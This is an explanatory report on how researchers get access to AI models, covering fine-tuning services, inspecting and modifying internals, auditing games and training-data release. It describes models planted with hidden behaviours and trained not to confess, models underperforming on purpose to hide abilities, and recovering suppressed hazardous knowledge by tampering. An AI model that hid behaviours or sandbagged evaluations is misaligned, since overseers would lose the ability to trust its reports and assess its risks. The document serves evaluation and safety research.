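The trained pair of matrices is called an adapter. One server can hold a single copy of the original model alongside many customers' adapters, which makes LoRA attractive to companies that sell fine-tuning. Tinker offers only LoRA, and Microsoft uses it for hosted fine-tuning on Azure.

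In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, and in some settings when batch sizes were large. The company sells a LoRA service, so it stood to gain from the result, but it also published the conditions under which LoRA does worse.

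Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can get the same scores and still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. A shop that wants its messages sorted can ignore this difference, but it matters to a researcher who uses LoRA to study what full fine-tuning does inside a model.

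### Three ways to grant fine-tuning

A provider can offer fine-tuning without sharing the model's weights, either by running a whole training job for the customer or by letting the customer direct each training step. It can also publish the weights and let people train the model on their own machines.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who chooses the loss | Who keeps the result |
|---|---|---|---|
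| Hosted job, as at OpenAI | The provider | The provider; the customer picks a method and can write graders | The provider, which runs it for the customer |
| Training steps, as in Tinker | The service, which mostly trains models whose weights are public anyway | The user, within what log-probabilities can express | The service stores it; the user can download it |
| Downloaded weights | The user | The user | The user |

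A hosted job requires the least work from the customer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires a file of at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, since OpenAI has seen improvements with 50 to 100 examples. The customer chooses a base model, a method and a few settings, such as the number of passes through the file. OpenAI trains the model and returns a name to use in later requests. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) told customers that their fine-tuned models would remain "entirely under your control". Customers can't move the model elsewhere, though, and can use it only as long as OpenAI keeps the base model running.

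Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* describes a service that divides the same work into separate calls. The user writes a loop that runs on an ordinary computer. A call to `forward_backward` sends a batch of examples to the company's servers, which compute the loss and the gradients. A call to `optim_step` uses those gradients to update the weights. The user can then call `sample` to see how the model answers, and `save_state` to store the weights and the running averages needed to resume training. Between any two calls, the user can change the data, the loss or the grader. In reinforcement learning, the user's program scores the answers, so a task can run over many turns and involve tools. Thinking Machines Lab says the AI safety group Redwood Research was an early user and ran reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

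Tinker's servers compute and apply the gradients, so users can direct training without needing to see them. Researchers disagree about whether such access is grey-box or white-box. Users can also score text, because forward_backward returns log-probabilities for any text they supply. Customers of the leading closed models have mostly lost this ability.

Tinker users can also download a fine-tuned model and run it on another company's servers, so they don't lose it if Tinker closes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes separate checkpoints for resuming training, sampling and downloading. The company keeps each checkpoint until the user deletes it or it expires, and only the owner of a training run can publish its checkpoints to other Tinker users. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* documents calls with the same names as Tinker's, so this kind of access no longer depends on one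 company.

Some models are available by more than one route. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model with 975 billion parameters that anyone could download or fine-tune on Tinker. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reported on 6 November that customers could already train the model's successor, Inkling 2 Small, on Tinker, and that the company planned to release the weights the following week. In the meantime, outsiders could change the model but not copy it. An adapter would have been little use to them elsewhere, because it works only when added to the original weights.

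People who download the weights have the most freedom. They can freeze layers, write a loss that depends on activations, or do full fine-tuning. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* notes that companies can also train on private data and run the result on infrastructure they control. Free software helps, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce Thinking Machines Lab's experiments with an open library. But someone still has to get the chips and fix failed runs. One academic in Bucknall and Trager's study was allowed to use the largest downloadable models but couldn't manage the training. Tinker would probably suit that academic better.

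### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 for themselves in August 2023, and thousands of organisations went on to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now ending the service in three steps, with dates that appear in OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

- On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there.
- On 2 July 2026 it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
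- From 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new job.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026, more than two months before the general cut-off. It set the same date for o4-mini, the only model that supported reinforcement fine-tuning, so that form of fine-tuning would end then too.

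*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the reasons OpenAI gave in an email to developers. The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety.

This argument is fair for the shop, because a capable model can probably sort messages correctly from a page of instructions, which the shop can change in a minute. But the argument doesn't help people who study fine-tuning itself. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that a project would be impossible without fine-tuning, because it was about how a model's behaviour responds to training. Researchers had already lost the ability to fine-tune OpenAI's newest models, though. The company's guides to supervised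 and reinforcement fine-tuning list only GPT-4.1, its two smaller versions and o4-mini, all from April 2025.

Other large providers hadn't followed OpenAI when Sawers wrote in May 2026. Business customers could still buy managed fine-tuning of Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and of Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. These services may not cover either company's strongest models.

### What fine-tuning reveals about hidden abilities

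A model may have an ability that it doesn't show in ordinary use. It might refuse the task, misread the test format or, more worryingly, do badly on purpose. Evaluators call such abilities latent, and fine-tuning is one way to reveal them. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager found that most evaluations needed only sampling, but "preferably after dedicated fine-tuning".

Suppose a model scores 5% on a chemistry test, and 60% after an evaluator fine-tunes it on 50 solved problems. Fifty short answers can't contain much chemistry, so the model probably had most of the knowledge already and learned from the examples to use it. If the evaluator had used 500,000 problems, the model could have learned the chemistry from them. So the size and content of the training set matter as much as the final score. The evaluator should also test on problems that weren't in the training set, and could give the same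 training to a weaker model. If the weaker model reaches 60% too, both models probably learned the skill or the answers from the examples.

Reinforcement learning supplies even less information for each answer. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. If each attempt yields one bit, recording whether the answer was right or wrong, the run supplies about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The company used this figure to explain why even a tiny adapter is large enough. It also suggests that the model had most of the necessary mathematical ability before this training, although the training may have combined existing skills in new ways.

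A failed attempt to bring out an ability by fine-tuning is much weaker evidence than a successful one. A model might be able to do a task but show it in only 1 of 10,000 answers. A reinforcement run with 500 prompts and eight answers to each draws 4,000 answers in one pass, so the chance of even one success is about 33%. Without a success, the training has nothing to reward, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Supervised training on a few worked examples beforehand could raise the success rate enough for reinforcement to work. Even then, a failure shows only that this data, method and amount of computing didn't bring the ability out.

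How much a successful fine-tuning result matters depends on who else can train the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could repeat what the evaluator did. If the model is closed and nobody outside the developer can fine-tune it, the result is closer to a warning about what could happen if the weights leaked or someone found a prompt that worked as well as the training.

### How providers screen training

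Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards that a developer trained into a model, so OpenAI's service runs checks at several points. Before a reinforcement fine-tuning job begins training, an automated system screens the customer's training and test files. Customers can reuse, without delay, any file that passes.

OpenAI then tests the finished model for 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If the model misses the pass threshold for any category, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. The customer can change the data and train again. In 2024 OpenAI said that it also ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models continuously and monitored how customers used them. It still advises customers to do their own testing, which is sensible because a model can pass general tests and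 still behave badly in the job it was trained for.

Checks meant to catch fine-tuned models that no longer refuse harmful requests can also block legitimate evaluators, who may need to train refusals away to measure a dangerous ability. These evaluators would need an exemption or a helpful-only version of the model.

Tinker's customers have more responsibility for what they train on. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* makes them responsible for the datasets they upload. The company could in principle screen those datasets, since the text passes through its servers, but it cannot screen a custom loss function that stays on the customer's machine. When the base model is public, blocking a finished model would also achieve less than it does at OpenAI, because the customer could repeat the training elsewhere. People who train downloaded weights on their own computers face no screening,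 whatever the licence requires.

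## Inspecting and modifying a model's internals

Researchers inspect or modify a model's internals mostly for interpretability, the study of how those internals produce the model's behaviour. An evaluator might do it to find out whether a model that declines to answer a question still has the answer in its activations. Sampling and fine-tuning, by contrast, can be done without looking inside the model.

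### The forms of each style

Bucknall and Trager divide inspecting into five forms, mostly by which part of the model a researcher observes. Four of them have a matching form of modifying.

| Part of the model | Inspecting | Modifying |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Reading the learned weights | Replacing some weights with other numbers |
| Activations and attention | Reading what the model computes for one input | Overwriting those numbers while the model runs |
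| Gradients | Reading how the loss would change with each weight | None listed |
| Embeddings and residual stream | Reading the numbers that pass between layers | Overwriting those numbers or adding to them |
| Custom computations | Running one's own calculation on any of these without changing them | Running a calculation that changes them |

An attention pattern records how each token divides its attention among the tokens up to that point. In "The capital of France is", the last token might give 0.6 of its attention to "France" and split the other 0.4 among the rest. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the network. The residual stream *r* begins as that embedding, and each layer *f* adds its own result to it:

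$$r_{k+1} = r_k + f_k(r_k)$$

The stream therefore carries the results of earlier layers to later ones. Bucknall and Trager treat this form of access as specific to transformers, so networks with other designs may have no equivalent.

Researchers can inspect gradients, but there is no matching form of access for modifying them, perhaps because gradients affect the model only in training. Most research on internals concerns activations anyway. One interviewee told Bucknall and Trager in 2023 that all interpretability techniques were based on activations.

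### A worked example

Imagine a tiny model that completes sentences about capital cities and can give only two answers, "Paris" and "Madrid". One of its middle layers has two units, with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂. The last layer turns them into logits:

$$z_{\text{Paris}} = 2h_1 + 0h_2, \qquad z_{\text{Madrid}} = 4$$

For "The capital of France is", the activations are 3 and 5, the logits are 6 and 4, and the probability of "Paris" is 0.88. For "The capital of Spain is", the activations are 1 and 2, the logits are 2 and 4, and the probability of "Paris" is 0.12.

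A researcher with permission to inspect activations can read these four numbers. Both units have higher activations for France, which suggests they are related to the country, but two prompts are too few to rule out a coincidence.

The next step is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. The researcher writes several hundred prompts about the two countries in varied wordings, labels each one and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

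$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ah + b)}}$$

Here *q* is the estimated probability that the prompt is about France. Training adjusts *a* and *b* and leaves the model unchanged. For the first unit, *a* = 4 and *b* = −8 give 0.98 on the French prompt and 0.02 on the Spanish one. For the second unit, *a* = 2 and *b* = −7 give 0.95 and 0.05. Both units evidently carry information about the country. But the last layer multiplies the second unit by zero, so that unit doesn't affect the model's answer. A probe can't reveal this, because it shows only what information is present.

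To find out what the model's output depends on, the researcher has to change the model's internals. Ablation means suppressing part of a model, often by setting it to zero, and observing the effect on the output. On the French prompt, setting the second unit to zero leaves "Paris" at 0.88. Setting the first unit to zero changes the logits to 0 and 4 and lowers "Paris" to 0.02, so the answer depends on the first unit.

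The figure of 0.02 is slightly misleading, though. It is lower than the 0.12 that the model gives "Paris" on the Spanish prompt, because the unit is never zero on either prompt. Researchers can instead set the unit to its average value, which is 2 here. Both logits are then 4 and each city gets a probability of 0.5, which better represents a model that doesn't know which country the prompt is about.

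Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. The researcher runs the Spanish prompt and copies the first unit's value of 1 into the run on the French prompt. "Paris" falls to 0.12, the same as on the Spanish prompt, although the text still mentions France. The difference in this one unit therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two answers. In a real model the effect usually spreads over many units, so patching one of them changes the answer only partly.

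| Step | What it shows | Permission it needs | Must the researcher see the activation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The unit is higher for France | Inspecting activations | Yes |
| Probe | The unit carries information about the country | Custom computations on activations | No |
| Ablation | The answer depends on the unit | Modifying activations, and sampling | No |
| Patching | The unit accounts for the difference between the answers | Modifying activations with values from another run, and sampling | No |

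### Neither style contains the other

Bucknall and Trager point out that a provider can grant permission to inspect a model's internals without permission to modify them, and vice versa. It could return activations but not allow changes to them. It could also let a researcher set the first unit to zero but return only the new answer, so the researcher would never learn that the unit's value had been 3.

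*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B. For the prompt "The truth is the", the code sets three units in one layer to 10, which changes the model's next word from "truth" to "lie". The code never reads the units' original values, but finding out which three to change presumably took some inspecting.

A researcher can inspect a model without seeing its internals. To train a probe this way, the researcher sends labelled prompts to the provider's server, which fits the probe and reports how often it is right on new prompts. The provider must limit what else the server returns. If it returned *a* and *b* for the first unit, the researcher could calculate −*b*/*a* = 2, the activation at which the probe switches from Spain to France. Patching also works this way, because the server can copy a value from one run to another without displaying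 it.

### Would this protect a developer's secrets?

Bucknall and Trager asked interviewees whether researchers could experiment on a model's internals without learning the exact values of its parameters. Their answers differed, but one tentatively thought so, because researchers understand some of the structures inside models well enough to test for them abstractly. This interviewee mentioned causal tracing, which disrupts a model's processing of a prompt and then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. This produces a map of where the model handles a fact, which a provider could share without the numbers behind it.

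Another interviewee had worked on editing weights and had never needed to read them, but thought that an interface for such work would still reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and kinds of layers. A third was more worried about the weights themselves. Some experiments require passing a gradient through a layer, and this interviewee thought that giving scientists what they needed to do this would expose the weights.

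The first two answers are compatible. A provider might hide every number and still have to tell researchers which layers exist, because they can't request a change to layer 40 without knowing it exists. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the developer minds competitors knowing how many layers the model has.

The third answer is harder to get around, as the toy model shows. Suppose the provider hides all activations but lets the researcher set the first unit to any value and see the resulting probabilities. On the French prompt, setting it to 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives "Paris" probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. The unmodified model also gives 0.88, so the hidden activation must be 3. Raising the activation from 2 to 3 increases the gap between the logits from 0 to 2, so the researcher also learns that the last layer's weight on this unit is 2.

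A gradient gives the weight away even faster. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* of "Paris", its rate of change with the first activation is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_1} = 2(p - 1) = 2 \times (-0.12) = -0.24$$

Anyone who knows *p* can divide −0.24 by −0.12 and recover the weight.

Real models have many layers with thousands of units each, so these calculations would be much harder, but they don't seem hopeless. Bucknall and Trager warn that people with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty". The reasoning resembles that behind Carlini and colleagues' attack on the last layer. Someone who sees enough of a layer's inputs and the matching outputs can solve for its weights.

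Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) make the same point about systems in general in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*: letting outsiders inspect a system exposes it to leaks its owner didn't intend. Hiding the raw numbers therefore helps, but a provider would also have to limit how many experiments people run and how precise the answers are. Bucknall and Trager left both inspecting and modifying out of the interface they recommended for researchers because the internals were sensitive and the methods immature.

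### Where the boundaries lie

Editing weights and fine-tuning can produce the same model. In the toy model, a researcher could change the weight on the first unit from 2 to 1 by hand, which would lower the probability of "Paris" on the French prompt to 0.27. The researcher could instead train the model on the false sentence "The capital of France is Madrid". The gradient for that weight is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, so if only that weight may change, one training step with a step size of 0.38 also takes it from 2 to about 1. The researcher chooses the new weight when editing, while fine-tuning computes it from a loss and an example.

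Some methods fall between fine-tuning and modifying. The interviewee who had worked on editing imagined an interface that would take a question, the model's current answer, the desired answer and an algorithm to apply to chosen components. Since the algorithm finds the new weights, this looks like fine-tuning on one example with most of the model frozen. But Bucknall and Trager list a paper on editing a model's factual associations under modifying.

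Other projects combine the styles. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to train two LoRA adapters one after the other, then merged them with a direct edit, adding their weights together.

How long a change lasts probably matters more to a provider. A changed weight affects every later answer until someone restores it, whereas a changed activation affects only one run. A provider therefore has the same reasons to test a model with edited weights as a fine-tuned one.

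**Embedding services.** In August 2023 OpenAI and Google each sold a service that turned a customer's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that programs could use to find documents with similar meanings. Bucknall and Trager didn't count this as inspecting, because the services didn't show the embeddings inside the models that generated text. Google's service used a separate model. The list of numbers is that model's finished output, so using such a service is closer to sampling.

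**System prompts.** A system prompt is text that a developer or customer puts before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. It changes the model's activations and can greatly change its answers, but the model still computes those activations from the text in the ordinary way. Changing the system prompt is therefore sampling with a different input. Patching overwrites activations directly, so a patched run may contain a combination of activations that no text could produce.

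Soft prompt tuning overlaps with prompting, fine-tuning and modifying a model's internals. A developer puts a few trainable embeddings in front of the user's text and adjusts them using gradients, while the model's weights stay fixed. Training these embeddings is a kind of fine-tuning, and inserting them modifies the model's embeddings, though the result works much like a system prompt. One interviewee suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service worked this way in 2023 but had no way to check.

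### What internal access adds to an evaluation

Researchers have tried to measure the value of internal access with auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour and test whether an investigator finds the behaviour more often with a particular tool than without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for this purpose from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the models' details are public. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers planted the behaviour in half the models with example conversations and in the other half with invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

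The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Some of the tools used the model's internals:

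- A steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting kinds of prompt, which the tool adds to the activations during a new run. In the toy model, the difference for the first unit is 3 − 1 = 2, and adding it on the Spanish prompt makes the model answer "Paris".
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates activations into features that people can interpret more easily.
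- The logit lens applies the model's last step to activations from an earlier layer, which shows what words the model was leaning towards at that point.
- An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in words.

Steering is a form of modifying, and the other three tools inspect.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used no internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, without the usual conversation formatting. Tools that used internals did worse. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. One steering vector, meant to make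 the models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants internal access mainly to uncover hidden behaviour, but they don't show that the internals lack evidence of it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced accurate clues on their own often failed to help the agent. The agent used the tools too little, couldn't separate the clues from the noise, or didn't turn the clues into the right guess. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools.

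The best tool's success rate was above 80% on the models that had learned from documents. Its gains on the other models were modest and largely disappeared with the stronger training against confessing.

The three best tools relied on unusual forms of sampling, such as prefilling an answer or leaving out the chat formatting. Customers often lack these options too. An evaluator could still ask a closed developer for them, since granting them doesn't expose any internals.

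*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives a more encouraging example. A model refused to reveal a secret, but interpretability methods found strong signals of the female gender in its internals during the refusal. The auditor had an easier job than the agent in *AuditBench* because it received some information about the secret in advance and had to make a single guess.

Both projects planted the behaviours they looked for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from models with planted behaviours can vary a lot with the training method, and that tools that work on these models may not work on behaviours that arise naturally. A tool might detect traces of the planting rather than the behaviour.

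The results are more favourable for dangerous abilities, although they come mostly from fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of a small Llama model whose training had suppressed hazardous knowledge of biology. They compared five prompting methods for recovering this knowledge with six methods that changed the model's weights or activations, which they call tampering. On 64 of the 65 versions, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompting methods. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also supplied a prompting method that most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that method on 60 versions. An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate, possibly too high, of what some future prompt might extract.

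Changing activations was less powerful, but its success tended to rise and fall with that of the prompts, which makes it useful for prediction. In one comparison, Che and colleagues predicted how vulnerable each version was to the worst prompt. Adding tampering results to the prompting results raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83, which increased the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%. This gain is moderate, and it may not hold for much larger models, because all 65 versions came from one model with 8 billion parameters.

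### Experiments on someone else's computers

Inspecting or modifying a large model requires expensive hardware, even for someone who has downloaded its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on graphics chips. They also reviewed interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

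The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs researchers' experiments on open-weight models it has already loaded, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer with a free program called NNsight. The program turns the experiment into an "intervention graph", which lists the calculations and where they connect to the model, and sends it to the server. The server runs the model and the experiment together and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

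The graph has two kinds of connection. "Getters" carry values from the model into the experiment, and "setters" carry values back into the model. Getters correspond closely to inspecting and setters to modifying, and a provider could in principle allow one kind and block the other. Patching uses a getter on the first prompt and a setter on the second. An experiment can combine them freely, except that it can't use a later value to change an earlier step that the value depended on. NNsight can also collect gradients, alter them as they pass through the network and run training loops, so one interface covers most of what Bucknall and Trager describe under inspecting, modifying and fine-tuning.

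Many people can share one loaded model, because each experiment affects only its own run and users work on a copy of the parameters. Petals, another system, spreads a model across volunteers' computers. Someone who wants to change an activation has to download it, change it and send it back, which is slow and necessarily reveals its value. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, lets researchers run any code on a remote model. That makes sharing unsafe, so every user needs a separate copy.

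In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, running experiments remotely on NDIF was faster than loading the model locally for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF was also much faster than Petals at patching, because it could do the whole calculation on the server and return only the result. A closed provider would want the same design to keep its model's internals secret. NDIF doesn't hide the internals, since users can save any values they want and could download most of the models anyway.

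NDIF didn't cover closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thought it was technically feasible for companies to offer the same kind of access while keeping their parameters secret, and encouraged them to do so. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues described how an interface could let evaluators use some tools that work on a model's internals without direct access to its parameters.

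In August 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered neither inspecting nor modifying. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) found in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that OpenAI's customers could see the loss and accuracy while fine-tuning a model, but not its internals. Miller and colleagues call this "limited examination", though it wouldn't count as inspecting under Bucknall and Trager's definition, because both figures come from the model's output probabilities.

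Miller and colleagues attribute such limits to companies' concerns about intellectual property, competition and revenue. Anthropic's researchers could already use Garçon to run experiments remotely on a closed model, so doing this is probably not the main difficulty. Opening such a tool to outsiders would mean replacing its unrestricted code with a fixed set of permitted operations, and then working out what people could infer from the results.

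## Which parts of a model support which styles of access

Sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting and modifying all act on a model that someone can run. Developers also share datasets, code and reports, and a style that works for a model may not make sense for these. Kembery and colleagues note that some aspects don't support every style, but they don't identify which. In this table, "yes" means that a person with permission could apply the style to the aspect itself.

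| Aspect | Sampling | Fine-tuning | Inspecting | Modifying | Other ways to share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Download |
| Activations | No | No | Yes | Yes, for one run | None |
| Outputs and chains of thought | Yes | No | No | No | Transcripts, summaries |
| Training data | No | No | No | No | Download, search, yes-or-no queries, description |
| Training snapshots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Download |
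| Members of a model family | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Download |
| Code and architecture | No | No | No | Borderline | Publication, description |
| Documentation | No | No | No | No | Publication, confidential disclosure |
| Safety classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Download, a switch to turn them off |
| System prompt and agent scaffolding | No | No | No | No | Disclosure, permission to replace them |

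Weights and outputs both support sampling, because sampling runs the weights and returns the outputs. Every run also produces activations, but sampling doesn't return them. Fine-tuning changes activations only by changing the weights.

Outputs can't themselves be trained, though a developer can use them as examples to train a model. Editing a chain of thought, like changing a system prompt, is sampling with a new input, because it gives the network different text to process.

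Architecture is a borderline case. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so deleting the line of code that runs layer 12 has the same effect as setting that layer's result to zero. Researchers might call this either a code edit or an ablation.

A safety classifier is usually a separate model that takes a prompt or an answer and scores how harmful it is. People can run it on text of their choice, train it on new examples, and read or change its activations. A list of banned words can do a similar job, but it isn't a model and would get "no" in all four columns. Agent scaffolding is ordinary software that assembles an agent's prompts, runs its tools and passes the results back to the model. An evaluator who swaps one scaffold for another is still sampling from the model inside it.

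Every aspect with "yes" in all four columns has weights. Snapshots, family members and classifiers are all models, each with its own activations and outputs. A developer with one main model, five snapshots and two classifiers has eight models. With four access styles for each, the developer has 32 combinations to allow or refuse.

### The "meta" category

Bucknall and Trager use a category called "meta" for what their four styles don't cover. It has four parts: training datasets, training snapshots, model families and model information. Model information includes the architecture, the number of parameters and the training procedure.

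The "meta" category combines models with datasets and model information. Snapshots and family members are models, so a researcher who is offered one still needs permission to sample from it or inspect it. They belong under "meta" only because *which* model a developer offers is a separate question from what people may do with it. Datasets and model information don't fit the four styles. Drawing a random sample of documents from a dataset is a way of reading it and involves no model.

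Bucknall and Trager don't list safety classifiers or agent scaffolding, but Charnock and colleagues do. By 2026, these were a large part of what an evaluator might want to examine.

Missing information about how a model was trained can invalidate a finding. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores outputs based on people's preferences. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the model hadn't been trained this way, so the explanation failed. More samples would not have revealed the mistake, because the author was wrong only about what caused the outputs.

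An interviewee who studied whether training in one area changes behaviour in others had a similar problem with data. If a model did something worrying, the researcher couldn't tell whether it had copied the behaviour from its training examples or generalised from something else.

### Snapshots and families

A training snapshot, or checkpoint, is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Researchers use snapshots to find out when a behaviour appeared. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its answers after learning from general text, 6% after supervised fine-tuning and 30% after training on people's preferences. The last stage probably caused most of the increase. Someone with only the finished model could measure the 30% but would have to guess which stage it came from.

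*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracked bias in this way through the main training stages of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The snapshots of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions don't form a single sequence, because the institute made these versions by merging several runs at the end of one stage. The study therefore had to use one run to represent that stage.

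A snapshot's weights are enough for all four styles of access. Continuing the original training exactly also requires the training software's running averages and the order of the training data. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a release that includes the data order and 386 full training states, any of which a researcher can resume.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used this kind of access to rerun part of a model's training with one change, which they could not have done with the finished weights alone. They took the smallest OLMo 2 model as it was before the last 50 billion tokens of its main training and trained it on the official data in the official order, but replaced about 0.2% of the pieces with their own documents. The institute had already released the model from its original run, so the researchers could compare two models whose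 training data differed only in those pieces.

A model family is a set of models that differ in a systematic way, such as size or amount of fine-tuning. Families of different sizes let researchers study scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with size, data and computing power. The Allen Institute also released three runs of the stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated, each with the data in a different order, which lets researchers check whether a result depends on the order.

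A family is useful for such comparisons only if researchers know how its members differ. Bucknall and Trager cite a team that wanted to measure the effect of training a model to follow instructions. The team had access to both OpenAI's InstructGPT and GPT-3, but decided not to compare them because, without documentation, it couldn't tell whether the two had started from the same base model.

Some developers release a version from each stage of training. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, present two models from a Swiss public project and publish separate versions from after the main training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, they also publish a version from after preference training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model trained on AMD chips. These versions are both snapshots and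 a family of models with different amounts of fine-tuning.

### Versions without safeguards

Evaluators of dangerous abilities often ask for a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but has had no training to refuse harmful ones. They may also ask the developer to switch off the safety classifiers.

Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 requests for help with a weapon to a finished product. A classifier stops 90% of them, so 1,000 reach the model. The model refuses 95% of those and answers 50. A second classifier blocks 80% of the answers, and the evaluator receives 10. Ten answers are too few to judge the model's ability well, and the evaluator can't tell how much each safeguard contributed.

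With the classifiers off, the evaluator would receive about 500 answers, if the model refused the same share of all requests. If the evaluator also had a helpful-only version, nearly all 10,000 requests would get an answer, and the evaluator could grade how useful they were. The evaluator could also switch the safeguards back on one at a time to measure what each one stops.

Test results without safeguards matter because a clever prompt or theft of the weights could defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning that a company can make a system look less dangerous than it would be after such a failure if it reports only results with safeguards on. But tests without safeguards exaggerate what an ordinary user can do, so an evaluator assessing the product itself needs both sets of results.

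*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) recommends giving outside evaluators the "base model", a version without safety measures such as fine-tuning. A base model differs somewhat from a helpful-only model because it has learned to continue text. It may answer a question with more questions, so it can fail a test for reasons unrelated to ability. The paper notes that a developer can provide such a version through an API without handing over the weights.

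Developers have good reason to be careful with these versions, because a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and a leaked record of successful tests would help other attackers. Sharing classifiers carries a similar risk, but developers can offer different levels of access to them. Charnock and colleagues list three: letting evaluators turn a classifier off, showing them its response to each prompt or answer, and letting them inspect and test it separately from the main model.

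### From the whole dataset to one string

Training data doesn't support any of the four styles, but developers can share it in many ways. The most complete is to publish exactly what the model was trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025) distinguishes data mixes, the tokens the developers used, from the larger pools those tokens came from. The pool of cleaned text for the first stage holds 9 trillion tokens. Someone with only the pool couldn't tell which of its tokens were used in training. Apertus 1.5 comes with a list of its datasets and their versions and licences, and all the datasets are open to download.

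Few people can make full use of such a release. *Beyond Release* describes the Pile, a dataset of about 1.3 terabytes, as relatively easy to host. Banaei and colleagues had to search about nine terabytes to check that their test documents were not in OLMo 2's training data.

A search service lets people look through training data without downloading it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's answer and finds passages in it that appear word for word in the model's training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds, using an index of every starting position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows.

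For the text "the cat sat", the index would list "cat sat", "sat" and "the cat sat". A search for "cat slept" lands between the first two entries. Comparing it with these shows that "cat" occurs in the data but "cat slept" doesn't. The program therefore needs to check only the entries next to the search term, however large the dataset is.

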